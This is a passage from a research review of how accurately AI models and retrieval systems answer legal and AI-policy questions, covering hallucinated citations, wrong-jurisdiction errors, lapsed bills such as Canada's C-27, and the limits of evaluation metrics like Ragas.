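STARA answered yes in 181 cases where the Department's tables implied no. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 and concluded that the lawyers had missed a valid provision in 135. STARA made reasoning errors in another 44 and cited the wrong state's law in two. Counting the 135 as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.91.

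Many of the omissions concerned when a state can waive repayment of benefits it paid by mistake. The Department's table listed financial hardship as California's only ground for a waiver, but the statute also allows one when recovery would be unfair to someone who wasn't at fault, or when the employer induced the overpayment. Afane and colleagues suggest that the lawyers missed provisions because states use different words for the same idea and sometimes put the relevant text in definitions or cross-references.

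Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved outdated rules. For example, it reported a method of calculating benefits that Michigan applies only to claims from before October 2000. The old rule is still printed in the state's legal code, and it was unclear from the question whether such rules counted.

Wrong-jurisdiction errors were rare, probably because STARA works through one state's code at a time and so doesn't need the jurisdiction matching that caused problems in CrossLex.

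STARA also missed provisions that the lawyers had found. The paper reports 69 such misses, though its published scores imply more than 80. Two questions account for 24 of the misses. States word the rules covered by those questions in many different ways, and the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant passage before it reached the model. In other cases, the rule was in a regulation or an agency's interpretation, and STARA had searched only statutes.

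In the preface to its *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021), the U.S. Department of Labor calls the document "not an official interpretation" and invites states to send corrections. The tables don't cite the underlying law, so a reader can't tell whether a blank means the lawyers found no rule or overlooked one. A comparison of AI laws would be easier to check if every entry had a citation and every "no" listed the documents searched.

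### Correcting only the disputed answers

Afane and colleagues concentrated on answers where STARA and the Department disagreed. This favors STARA because, on yes-or-no questions, correcting the answer key can only raise STARA's score where the two disagreed and only lower it where they agreed. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically recheck cases where both answers were no, so a provision that both missed still counts as a correct answer for STARA.

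A rough estimate suggests that this bias is small. STARA found 87 percent of the provisions in the Department's tables. If it was equally good at finding provisions that the tables left out, the 135 it found would be 87 percent of about 155. The other 20 or so would be missing from both the tables and STARA's results, which would lower STARA's accuracy by about one percentage point. The real number could be higher because a lawyer's keyword search and STARA's filter can both miss provisions with unusual wording. Surani and colleagues raised the same concern about their own estimates.

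The corrections can also be doubtful, as with one about how Missouri decides who qualifies for benefits. States usually look at a person's earnings over four past quarters, called the base period, and some offer an alternative period to people who earned too little in the usual one. STARA listed Missouri among these states, citing § 288.501 of its code, and the researchers counted Missouri's absence from the Department's list as an omission.

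But the section takes no effect until the US Secretary of Labor certifies it. According to a note in Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020), this had not happened by 2016, and the condition was still in FindLaw's *Missouri Revised Statutes Title XVIII. Labor and Industrial Relations § 288.501*, last updated in January 2025. Unless certification came later, the lawyers were right to leave Missouri out. Afane and colleagues mention that the section has conditions but still count it as valid. They treated Michigan's expired rule as an error, so they don't seem to have applied one standard to rules that are in the code but not in effect.

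The main result would probably hold even if some of the 135 corrections were wrong. If a third of them were, STARA's accuracy would still be about 89 percent. Independent specialists could settle the matter by checking the disputed answers and a random sample of the agreed ones, without knowing which answers came from STARA.

The corrected score is also a poor basis for comparing STARA with the commercial tools, which were scored only against the original key. Using a corrected key wouldn't necessarily raise their scores. The researchers found five states with self-employment programs, or laws authorizing them, that the Department had missed. The LexisNexis tool had found only two of the five, so it would gain two correct answers and lose three.

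### From states to countries

American states' unemployment laws are unusually easy to compare because they operate within a joint federal-state scheme and must address the same minimum set of issues, often in wording modeled on the federal statute. Countries' AI laws have no shared template. One country may deal with AI incidents in an AI statute, while another relies on product-safety law or court decisions that never mention AI. There is also no obvious equivalent of the federal rule to compare each country's law against.

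STARA and the lawyers missed some provisions because of differences in wording, even though the state codes are all in English. Searching across countries would require suitable search terms in every language, or a model that reads each document in full. Translation could also introduce errors that LaborBench can't measure.

Access to the texts is another obstacle. Even for the United States, Hariri and Ho found little standardization in how states publish their codes, and used a private publisher's copies. Their collection has statutes from all 50 states but regulations from only 45. According to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA can add other legal codes if they exist in a well-structured digital format, which many national codes may lack.

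The United Kingdom does publish its legislation in such a format. Kanwal, Robaldo and colleagues used it in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Jurisdictional Variations?* to test whether GPT-4o could find differences between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland in six Acts. On one housing Act, the model's output covered 57 percent of the relevant sections in the first run and 91 percent in the second. Someone who ran it only once could have missed a large part of the Act without knowing. Their tool can't yet process other countries' laws because it depends on the British format.

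In Hariri and Ho's tests, search generally raised the average F1 more for less populous states, by 0.30 for Idaho but only 0.05 for California. Search might also help more with countries whose laws get little attention online, provided the system can obtain the current official text.

AI policy also relies heavily on guidelines, strategies and other instruments that aren't statutes. STARA's statute-only search missed rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because those rules were in regulations or policy documents. The same approach would miss Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework.

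## Invented law and law from the wrong country in free-text answers

The systems tested on LaborBench answered yes or no, so they had little opportunity to make up a law. An official who asks a chatbot how Brazil regulates AI gets several paragraphs with article numbers, dates and perhaps court rulings, any of which can be wrong. Research on such errors began with American case law, after a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

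### The first error rates

For *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the US federal courts and asked ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about them. The models answered from training alone. The researchers ran more than 800,000 queries across 14 tasks, which ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating what the case held.

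For nine of the tasks, the researchers could compare the answers with existing legal databases. Any answer that differed from the record counted as a hallucination, so naming the wrong judge counted as much as misstating the outcome. Refusals, which were rare, did not count as hallucinations. Across these nine tasks combined, ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent.

The other five tasks had no ready answer key, so the researchers asked each question twice, at a setting that lets answers vary, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. A model that makes the same mistake twice passes this test, so the test gives only a minimum error rate.

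Every case in the main test was real, so the often-quoted figure of 58 percent isn't the share of invented cases. The models did best at confirming that a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes for any case. The random sample included many obscure cases. The models did better on newer and better-known cases and on those from prominent courts, so a lawyer asking about landmark rulings would probably have seen fewer errors.

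Dahl and colleagues also found that models often accepted false assumptions in questions. This matters for AI law because many bills never pass. For example, a model asked when Canada's AI and Data Act took effect might give a date, even though the bill lapsed.

Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4.

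The same two publishers' survey tools also made many errors on LaborBench in 2026. Those tools are different products that do a different job, so the two studies can't show whether the publishers' tools have improved.

### Recognizing the right answer and writing one

Most of this early evidence concerned American law and models that are now obsolete. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports how 15 models, including several from 2026, handled 1,042 questions on Colombian law. The models had no internet access. They chose from four options on 305 questions and wrote answers to the rest.

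Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 86.9 percent and GPT-5.4 with 85.9 percent. On the written answers, no model scored above 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 45 percent score measures how closely a model's answers match ones written by an expert, not the share of answers that are correct, though the paper comes close to treating it as that share. Three-quarters of the score is an F1 score for factual points, and the rest is similarity in meaning. Suppose the expert's answer makes three points, and a model gives all three along with three more that are also true. Its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/3, so its F1 is 0.67. Even with perfect similarity, this correct answer would score 0.75.

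Human ratings are easier to interpret. A legal expert, with two students who checked the citations, rated 323 of the written answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated 41.8 percent useful to a practicing lawyer, while an automatic grader rated only 8.8 percent useful. The human figure covers all 15 models, some from 2024, so the leading models probably did better.

Writing a correct answer seems harder than recognizing one, but the study can't show how much harder because the two formats used different questions as well as different scoring. Asking the same questions in both formats would give a clearer measure.

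The models had most trouble with exact facts. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for the relevant article of a 2022 law on conciliation. Another asked which judge wrote the Constitutional Court's 2024 ruling on the use of AI in judicial decisions, and the models scored 0.07 on average. Some of the rulings in the test were newer than the models' training data, and a web search would probably have helped with those.

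Asking several chatbots and trusting the majority would not have worked well here for someone without access to an expert. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly may be more informative. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times in their study of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. When more of the ten responses were identical, the most common response contained an error less often. Repetition can therefore flag doubtful answers, but it doesn't correct them, and a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

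### Real laws, wrong citations

The Colombian study also checked whether the cited law supported the answer. An automatic grader, GPT-5.4, classified 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions. It judged 53.2 percent correct. Another 45.2 percent referred to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6 percent referred to one that doesn't exist.

Invented references still occur, including in government papers. But checking only that each provision exists would have caught about 3 percent of the bad citations in Colombia. Invented laws were also rare in the answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

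Results varied widely between models. By the grader's count, 90.3 percent of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23.1 percent for Nemotron 49B, a smaller open model. GPT-5.4's figure should be read with some caution because the model graded itself and could have repeated its own mistakes. Manrique and colleagues found no sign that it favored its own answers in its general ratings, but they do not report the same check for citations. Their legal team also checked a sample of the citation verdicts. The team agreed whenever the grader reported a bad citation but found others that the grader had missed, so the study may undercount bad citations.

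Precedents seem to be harder for models than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to essay questions. A law school graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and found that 14.8 percent of the 2,575 statute mentions and 66.9 percent of the 441 precedent mentions were wrong.

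A mention counted as wrong if the name or number didn't match a real law or ruling, or if the model misquoted its content. A real but irrelevant statute would apparently have passed, which is one reason the Japanese error rate for statutes is so much lower than the rate of bad citations in Colombia.

The pooled figures also depend heavily on one model. OpenAI's o3 produced 60 percent of the mentions of statutes and precedents but 80 percent of the wrong ones. About 30 percent of its mentions were wrong, compared with 11 percent for the other two models combined. All three models are at least a year and a half old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

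Giving the models the text of the relevant statutes reduced the errors. When the models already had sample answers, adding the statutes lowered the share of wrong mentions from 17.6 to 5.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8 to 22.8 percent for o3. But a legally trained researcher had chosen those statutes by hand, while a policymaker comparing AI laws usually needs the system to find them.

Courts have still issued few rulings on AI laws, so the figures for statutes better match what a policymaker would ask about. But those figures may be too optimistic, because they come from long-established fields of law, as CrossLex's questions do.

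### Errors behind correct answers

Many AI systems now work as agents, which plan their research, run searches, read the results and write an answer. An error at any step can affect the answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law to find where such errors occur. An automatic grader read the record of each run and marked the passage responsible for each error.

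The grader looked for 27 kinds of error in two groups. Legal errors included leaving out an exception, giving the wrong deadline and citing a statute that doesn't exist. Process errors included using the wrong search tool and misreading a passage the search had returned.

The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89 percent of its runs. This rate is not typical of everyday use. For questions with a fixed answer, which make up just over half the tasks, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on all 24 attempts. The rate also counts a run with one error the same as a run with many.

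The results for correct answers are more relevant to policymakers. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68 percent of the correct answers came from runs with at least one legal error, and 37 percent from runs with a process error. Suppose an agent correctly tells the legislator that California requires incident reporting but misstates which developers must report. A check of the yes-or-no entry would miss the mistake, and the legislator could copy it into a bill.

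Legal errors were common even when process errors were less frequent. GPT-5.4 made the fewest process errors when it ran in LawThinker, a framework designed for legal research. It made process errors in 46 percent of those runs and legal errors in 90 percent.

### Law from the wrong country

In a 2024 test, the Australian law firm Allens asked GPT-4, Perplexity, Llama 2, Claude 2 and Gemini 1 to answer questions under Australian law, but many of the answers relied on UK or EU law. *Australia* (2024), an account by Allens's partner firm Linklaters, described the answers as "infected" by the law of larger jurisdictions.

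In one answer, Claude 2 cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*, supposedly an Australian ruling from 2022. No such case exists, but there is a well-known English case from 2004 called *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet*. The model had apparently replaced the British airline and the English court with Australian ones. A reader checking for foreign names would not have noticed anything odd. Linklaters didn't say how often such errors occurred, so its test is only an early observation.

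Curran and colleagues measured how error rates vary by city. Their rates for Los Angeles, London and Sydney are probably too low, because they counted a reply as error-free if it stated that no written law applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that reply about a quarter of the time. Excluding those replies raises the rates to 50, 61 and 68 percent, and the order of the cities stays the same.

Three cities are too few to test Curran and colleagues' suspicion that models do worse on smaller jurisdictions. Their best evidence is the difference between employment and housing questions in Australia. National law covers most employment questions there, and the error rate for these was 41 percent in Sydney, slightly below the 43 percent in Los Angeles. State law covers housing, where the error rate was 79 percent in Sydney and 55 percent in Los Angeles.

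This suggests that the amount written about a law matters more than the city. But the pattern isn't consistent, since national law also governs most family matters in Australia, and Sydney's error rate for these was still 56 percent, compared with 43 percent in Los Angeles. How the law is organized may also matter. The Los Angeles answers cited only 37 different laws, mostly California's large codes, while the London answers cited 78. A few large codes may be easier for a model to learn than dozens of separate acts. Running the same problems in 20 or 30 countries, including some with similar populations but different languages, would help separate these explanations.

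A model can also start by picking the wrong country. In Wang and Suresh's audit, telling models to give a single answer had a large effect in English but almost none in Chinese. Without added instructions, the models used US law or institutions in only about 24 percent of responses to English prompts but still used China's in 51 percent of responses to Chinese prompts.

The language of the prompt affected which country the models chose more than where the developer was based. When models from Chinese developers had to give a single answer in English, they chose the United States 81 percent of the time and China less than 1 percent. When models from US developers had to give a single answer in Chinese, they chose China 59 percent of the time and never chose the United States.

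Real questions usually contain more clues about the country than the short prompts in this study, so rates in everyday use may be lower. But the problem does occur in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice based on US tax rules.

Naming the country helps, but the Australian answers showed that it doesn't guarantee the model will keep to that country's law. Tools that search AI policy documents don't fully solve the problem either, since they can return passages from the wrong country.

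### When experts prefer the model's answer

Most of these studies didn't compare the models with people, so a high error rate doesn't show that a human expert would have done better. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Sixteen US contract law professors wrote short answers to the kind of questions first-year students ask. They then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student.

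When the professors compared a model's answer with a colleague's, they preferred the model's about 75 percent of the time. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook. The professors flagged 3.5 percent of the models' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1 percent of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1 to almost 40 percent.

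A preference for polished writing is unlikely to fully explain these results, because the models did about as well on questions about what a case or statute says as on questions of policy, and features such as length and structure explained only part of their advantage. Salinas and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested models without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use. However, first-year contract law is a standard subject in the country whose law models probably know best.

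Newer models have also done well outside the United States. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam, while 42 students averaged 12.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best student. The older models did much worse in Japan, where experts gave them an average of 25.6 out of 100, although the exams and the grading differ.

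Experts can prefer an answer that contains errors because they are only comparing it with another answer. The preferred answer may still give the wrong article number, and a reader often can't tell without opening the source. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors which answer they would rather give a student, but didn't ask them to grade correctness. In the Colombian study, how directly an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to how correct it was (correlation 0.08).

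A model can write better legal analysis than another and still cite law less accurately. When the models in the Japanese study received only the exam question, experts gave o3 an average of 29.8 points out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2. But 35 percent of o3's mentions of statutes and precedents were wrong, compared with 12 percent of GPT-4o's. o3 also cited law more than six times as often, and its answers contained many more false references.

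An answer can make one of the two kinds of error without the other. For example, it might correctly state that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents within 15 days, but cite Article 55 of the AI Act, which is about general-purpose models. Another answer might cite the correct article, Article 73, but claim that it applies to all AI systems. A professor could reasonably prefer either answer to a vague one from a colleague, but a legislator who relied on the second would misunderstand which systems the rule covers.

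People without legal training may be even less likely to notice such errors. According to *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), UK participants could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's but still favored the model's.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

It would be convenient to combine these studies into a single error rate, but they count different things:

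| Study | What the researchers counted | What made it an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Answers about US federal cases | Any difference from the record | 58–88% |
| Magesh and Surani | Answers from legal research tools | A false statement or an unsupportive source | 17–33% |
| Curran and colleagues | Summaries of a law | Any inaccuracy, even a slightly wrong subsection | 45–61% |
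| Choi and colleagues | Mentions of statutes and precedents | A wrong name or number, or misquoted content | 14.8% and 66.9% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Citations of numbered provisions | A provision that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | 46.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Complete agent runs | At least one of 27 kinds of error | 89–99% |

An error rate can be much higher when it counts answers containing an error instead of individual mentions of statutes. The Japanese answers averaged almost 14 such mentions each. If 14.8 percent of mentions were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 89 percent of answers would contain at least one error. The actual share is probably lower, because errors were more common in o3's answers, but it could still be several times 14.8 percent.

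The choice of questions also affects error rates. Dahl and colleagues sampled cases at random, including ones that few people ask about. Zhou and colleagues kept many questions because other models had failed them, which pushes error rates up. By contrast, CrossLex kept questions on which three models agreed.

Automatic graders also differ from human graders, and not always in the same direction. The automatic grader in Colombia was stricter than the human team. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded written answers from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It was more generous than the human examiners and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they found, so no standard correction would work for both automatic graders.

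None of the rates in the table comes from a comparison of countries' AI laws, and the models tested range from Llama 2 to GPT-5.4. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the graders and the definition of an error stay the same. For example, Choi and colleagues give good reason to check the court rulings a model cites before the statutes it cites, even though their exact percentages are out of date.

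## Search tools built to answer questions about AI policy

Commercial legal research tools search a publisher's database before answering, and the same design can work with a collection of AI policy documents. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, April 2026) describes such a system for policymakers who want to compare countries. The paper covers 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, ranging from the EU AI Act to national strategies.

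The coverage is uneven. Four North American jurisdictions supply 95 of the documents, while 11 African jurisdictions together supply 13. The collection has only one document for 45 of the 68 jurisdictions, so the system's answers about each of those places depend on a single text.

### From question to answer

The system works in five steps:

1. It splits laws and bills by article or section, so that each passage contains one provision. Provisions longer than 2,000 characters become several overlapping passages. Strategies and white papers have no articles, so the system cuts them into pieces of about 1,000 characters. This produces 38,750 passages.
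2. When a user asks a question, the system looks for the names of jurisdictions in it. GPT-4o mini handles other forms, such as "Chinese regulations".
3. It chooses one of three search routes.
4. It ranks the passages it finds.
5. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, writes an answer from the top five passages.

The route depends on the type of question:

| Type of question | Example | What the system searches |
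|---|---|---|
| A specific article | What does Article 17 of the GDPR say? | That article, which it looks up by number |
| One jurisdiction | What are Japan's AI governance guidelines? | Documents from that jurisdiction, or EU-level rules if an EU member state has no relevant documents of its own |
| A comparison | Compare the UK and Canada's approaches to AI regulation. | The whole collection |

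For the second and third routes, the search measures the distance in meaning between each passage and the question. A smaller distance means a better match. Ford and colleagues found that this often put reports about a law ahead of the law itself, so for questions about a single jurisdiction they multiply the distance by 0.6 for enacted laws and by 0.8 for proposed ones. They leave other documents unchanged. For example, an article of an enacted law with a distance of 0.80 gets an adjusted distance of 0.48, which puts it ahead of a passage from a strategy with a distance of 0.50.

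For comparisons, the system ranks passages differently, because favoring enacted law could let one country's statute crowd out another country's guidelines. It takes the best passage from each jurisdiction in turn until it has five, so a comparison of two countries uses two or three passages for each. The system can't cover more than five jurisdictions in one answer unless a single passage describes several, which makes it poorly suited to questions like the legislator's about which countries require incident reporting.

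### Scoring without an answer key

Ford and colleagues tested the system on 25 questions about a single jurisdiction and 25 that compared jurisdictions. They had no answer key, so GPT-4 scored the answers with a toolkit that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed for evaluating answers without one.

To score faithfulness, a model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages. If the passages support four of five claims, the score is 0.8.

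To score answer relevancy, a model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer would fit. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's question. An answer that gives Lyon as the capital of France would lead the model to write "What is the capital of France?" just as easily as the correct answer would. The toolkit's documentation, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, states that the score works "without evaluating factual accuracy".

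| Questions | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Single jurisdiction (25) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparisons (24) | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The table leaves out one comparison, between the African Union and Asia, because the system didn't recognize the jurisdictions and retrieved nothing.

The system's average of 0.75 on comparisons is probably low because it scored zero for relevancy on about one in five, not because it was somewhat worse at comparisons in general. Ford and colleagues mention five other questions with a relevancy of zero. At least four of these were almost certainly comparisons, since the single-jurisdiction average is too high to include more than one zero unless nearly every other score was perfect. The remaining comparisons must then have averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, about the same as the single-jurisdiction questions.

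### The missing half of a comparison

One of the failures was an answer to a question about how Egypt's and India's national AI strategies compare. It described the four pillars of Egypt's strategy but stated that the sources had no specific information about India's, "so a direct comparison cannot be fully made". The answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness and 0.0 for relevancy.

The collection included two Indian documents, but the comparison route searches all 38,750 passages at once, and the passages it returned mentioned India only briefly. Taking passages from each country in turn can't correct this, because it only balances countries already in the search results. Ford and colleagues conclude that this kind of search tends to find many similar passages from one jurisdiction instead of some from each.

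The zero is harder to explain, because most of the answer was about Egypt's strategy and a question written from it should have had something in common with the original. A likely reason is a rule in the toolkit's scoring method. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which documents a copy of the method, explains that the score becomes zero if the model flags the answer as noncommittal. If that happened here, the system scored zero for relevancy because it admitted that it lacked information. An invented account of India's strategy would have lowered its faithfulness score but could have earned a high relevancy score.

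Ford and colleagues similarly argue that an incomplete answer is better than a fabricated one in legal work, and that comparisons may need different scoring. They also suggest splitting each comparison into one question per country. This would probably have helped here, because the single-jurisdiction route would have searched only the Indian documents. Users can do the same by asking about each country separately.

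Some newer systems split questions automatically. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a legal research system in which one AI agent divides a question into three to five subtasks, other agents research them, and a final agent combines the results. But the system divides questions by legal issue rather than by country, and giving each country its own search in a ten-country comparison would require at least ten subtasks.

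### A lapsed bill with good scores

The comparison of the UK and Canada scored well, with 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.97 for relevancy. According to Ford and colleagues, the answer contrasted the UK's reliance on existing regulators with Canada's "emerging legislative framework", the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. But that bill had lapsed 15 months before the paper appeared.

The Act was part of Bill C-27. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, shows that the government introduced the bill on June 16, 2022. The House of Commons approved it in principle on April 24, 2023, and sent it to a committee, which held its last meeting on the bill on September 26, 2024. The bill never reached the next stage. The House of Commons lists the session as prorogued, or formally ended, on January 6, 2025.

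Canada's Bill C-27 lapsed on January 6, 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. Prorogation leaves unfinished bills "entirely terminated", according to the House of Commons procedure manual, *The Parliamentary Cycle*. The House can revive a bill in a later session, but C-27 did not become law (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*).

Neither score could have detected that the answer relied on a lapsed bill. Faithfulness compares the answer with the retrieved passages, and the bill's text does provide for the commissioner the answer mentions. The answer lost some marks for broad descriptions that went slightly beyond the passages, not for the lapse. Relevancy compares the original question with questions generated from the answer, and an outdated answer about Canada produces the same question as a current one.

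Adding the correct information could have lowered the faithfulness score. Suppose the retrieved passages supported four of the answer's five claims, for a score of 0.8. If the model had added from its own knowledge that the bill lapsed in January 2025, and no retrieved passage mentioned this, only four of six claims would have had support, and the score would have fallen to 0.67.

In another of Ford and colleagues' examples, the system was asked about Article 17 of the GDPR and correctly explained the right to have personal data erased. The answer scored only 0.5 for faithfulness, because the search had returned sentence fragments that didn't support all of it. An outdated answer had scored higher. Splitting laws by article should have prevented such fragments, so that step doesn't seem to have worked as intended.

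Searching by meaning can't detect that a bill has lapsed either. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a law's validity depends on formal events, such as enactment and termination, not on patterns in the text. The wording of Canada's bill didn't change when it lapsed, so neither did its similarity to any question.

A status label for each document would help if someone kept it up to date. Ford and colleagues record each document's status, giving "enacted", "draft" and "proposed" as examples, but they don't mention a label for lapsed bills. If C-27 is still labeled as proposed, questions about Canada alone could get worse results than comparisons, because the ranking would favor the lapsed bill over current strategies and voluntary guidelines.

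### Official pages that hide the lapse

Searching official sources would not necessarily have solved the problem. In April 2025, the Parliament of Canada's page on the bill still gave its current status as "At consideration in committee". In August 2026, the Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* still began with the statement that the government "has tabled" the bill. Another copy of the summary has a notice that it is archived and no longer updated, but a system that retrieved only a middle paragraph could miss the notice.

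Canada's plans have also changed since then. In June 2026 the government presented a new AI strategy and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). It also introduced Bill C-34, which would require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). A collection assembled before June would lack all three, even if its entry on C-27 was correct.

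*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) matched a collection of answers to legal questions with date-stamped versions of the laws they cited, and found that a third of the answers now cite at least one law no longer in force. Some of those laws were still valid when the answers appeared, so a check at publication would not have flagged them.

### Testing answers from AGORA

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (March 2026), Mathur, Rittner and colleagues at Purdue University tested a similar system on 947 documents from AGORA, the archive of AI policy documents. More than half of the 947 came from the US Congress. Unlike Ford and colleagues, they had reference answers, so they could score accuracy as well as relevancy. They took 300 questions and answers from articles on AI policy published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

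The answers came from Mistral 7B, a small open model that can run on modest hardware. The team compared a standard version of the search with one they had trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. They also trained a version of Mistral on people's choices between pairs of answers. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions without web search or access to AGORA.

| System | Relevancy | Accuracy |
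|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without search | 0.733 | 0.581 |
| Standard search, standard Mistral | 0.746 | 0.605 |
| Trained search, standard Mistral | 0.744 | 0.580 |
| Standard search, trained Mistral | 0.747 | 0.601 |
| Trained search, trained Mistral | 0.700 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without web search | 0.744 | 0.777 |

Partly correct answers apparently received partial credit, because several of the accuracy scores don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 300. With 300 questions, chance could explain most of the differences between the Mistral systems, but GPT-5.4's 17-point lead over the best of them is much too large to be due to chance.

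The table also provides direct evidence that relevancy is a poor indicator of correctness. GPT-5.4 was far more accurate than the standard Mistral system with search, but their relevancy scores were almost the same, so an official who saw only those scores would have no reason to prefer GPT-5.4.

A document collection may still be useful despite GPT-5.4's result. The study didn't test GPT-5.4 with AGORA, so it doesn't show how much the documents would have helped a stronger model. The source articles are also public and may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Some questions were about policies missing from AGORA, which put the search systems at a disadvantage.

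### Whether the search really improved

In the Purdue paper, the trained search didn't lead to more accurate answers. But on a separate set of 50 questions, training moved relevant passages closer to the top of the results. A common measure of this is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over all questions. It rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for the best trained version.

However, Mistral received the top 20 passages, not only the first. The standard search's top 20 included 59 percent of the relevant passages, compared with 48 to 51 percent for the three trained versions. Mistral may therefore have received less useful material from the trained versions, which could explain why its answers didn't improve.

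This comparison is uncertain too. Mathur and colleagues looked for relevant passages only in the standard search's top 50 results, so useful passages that only a trained version found didn't count. They acknowledge that this favors the standard search. A fairer test would have people judge the combined results of all the versions.

### When the right document is missing

Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger retrieval sometimes made wrong answers more confident. This can happen when the collection doesn't contain the right document. A better search then returns passages on the right subject, in similar legal language, but from the wrong year or country. These can be harder for a model to recognize as useless than the unrelated passages a poor search might return.

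One question was which section of the 2026 US defense authorization act creates AI research institutes. AGORA didn't contain that act, but it did contain earlier defense acts, which the search returned. The standard version of Mistral sometimes presented provisions from those earlier acts as part of the 2026 act. The trained version didn't make this error.

Another question was about the public sector's role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. AGORA had no documents on this, so the search returned passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The model wrote its answer as if these passages described South Korea. In some similar cases, its answers instead noted that the information was missing and named the countries the passages came from.

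In the third example, which covers only the search, one trained version returned a West Virginia bill on an AI task force as its sixth result for a question about AI policies that Virginia had enacted since 2023. Mathur and colleagues don't report whether this led to a wrong answer. They found that training generally reduced such mix-ups between authorities.

These examples make the explanation plausible but don't show how often it applies. The paper doesn't count confident errors or compare answers to the same question before and after the search improved. A direct test would be to remove the right document for some questions and count how often each version responds that it can't answer.

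Faithfulness scoring could detect the South Korean error, since a passage about Singapore doesn't support a claim about South Korea, but not the Canadian error, because those claims matched the text of the bill.

### What a newer model would fix

Both studies used older or smaller models to write the answers, so some of the errors may already be uncommon in current systems. Other errors would remain with any model given the same passages.

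| Problem | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea described from other countries' documents | A missing document and a small model that misused the others | Adding the document; a stronger model might at least notice that it is missing |
| No Indian strategy in the comparison with Egypt | A search that ranked both Indian documents too low | A separate search for each country |
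| Canada's lapsed bill described as emerging | A source with no sign of the lapse | Dated status labels, or a search of parliamentary records |
| A score of 0.5 for a correct answer on the GDPR | A metric that checks answers only against retrieved fragments | An answer key written by experts |

Model quality is only part of the first problem. It may matter in the Canadian case too, since a newer model's training data could include the fact that the bill lapsed, but the model might still follow the retrieved text. The Purdue team's experts also found misreadings that a stronger model might have avoided in answers about Turkey's AI strategy.

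Another advantage of a model that can run its own searches is that it can search again if a country is missing from the results. The two systems above search once and then answer.

### Systems that search the web

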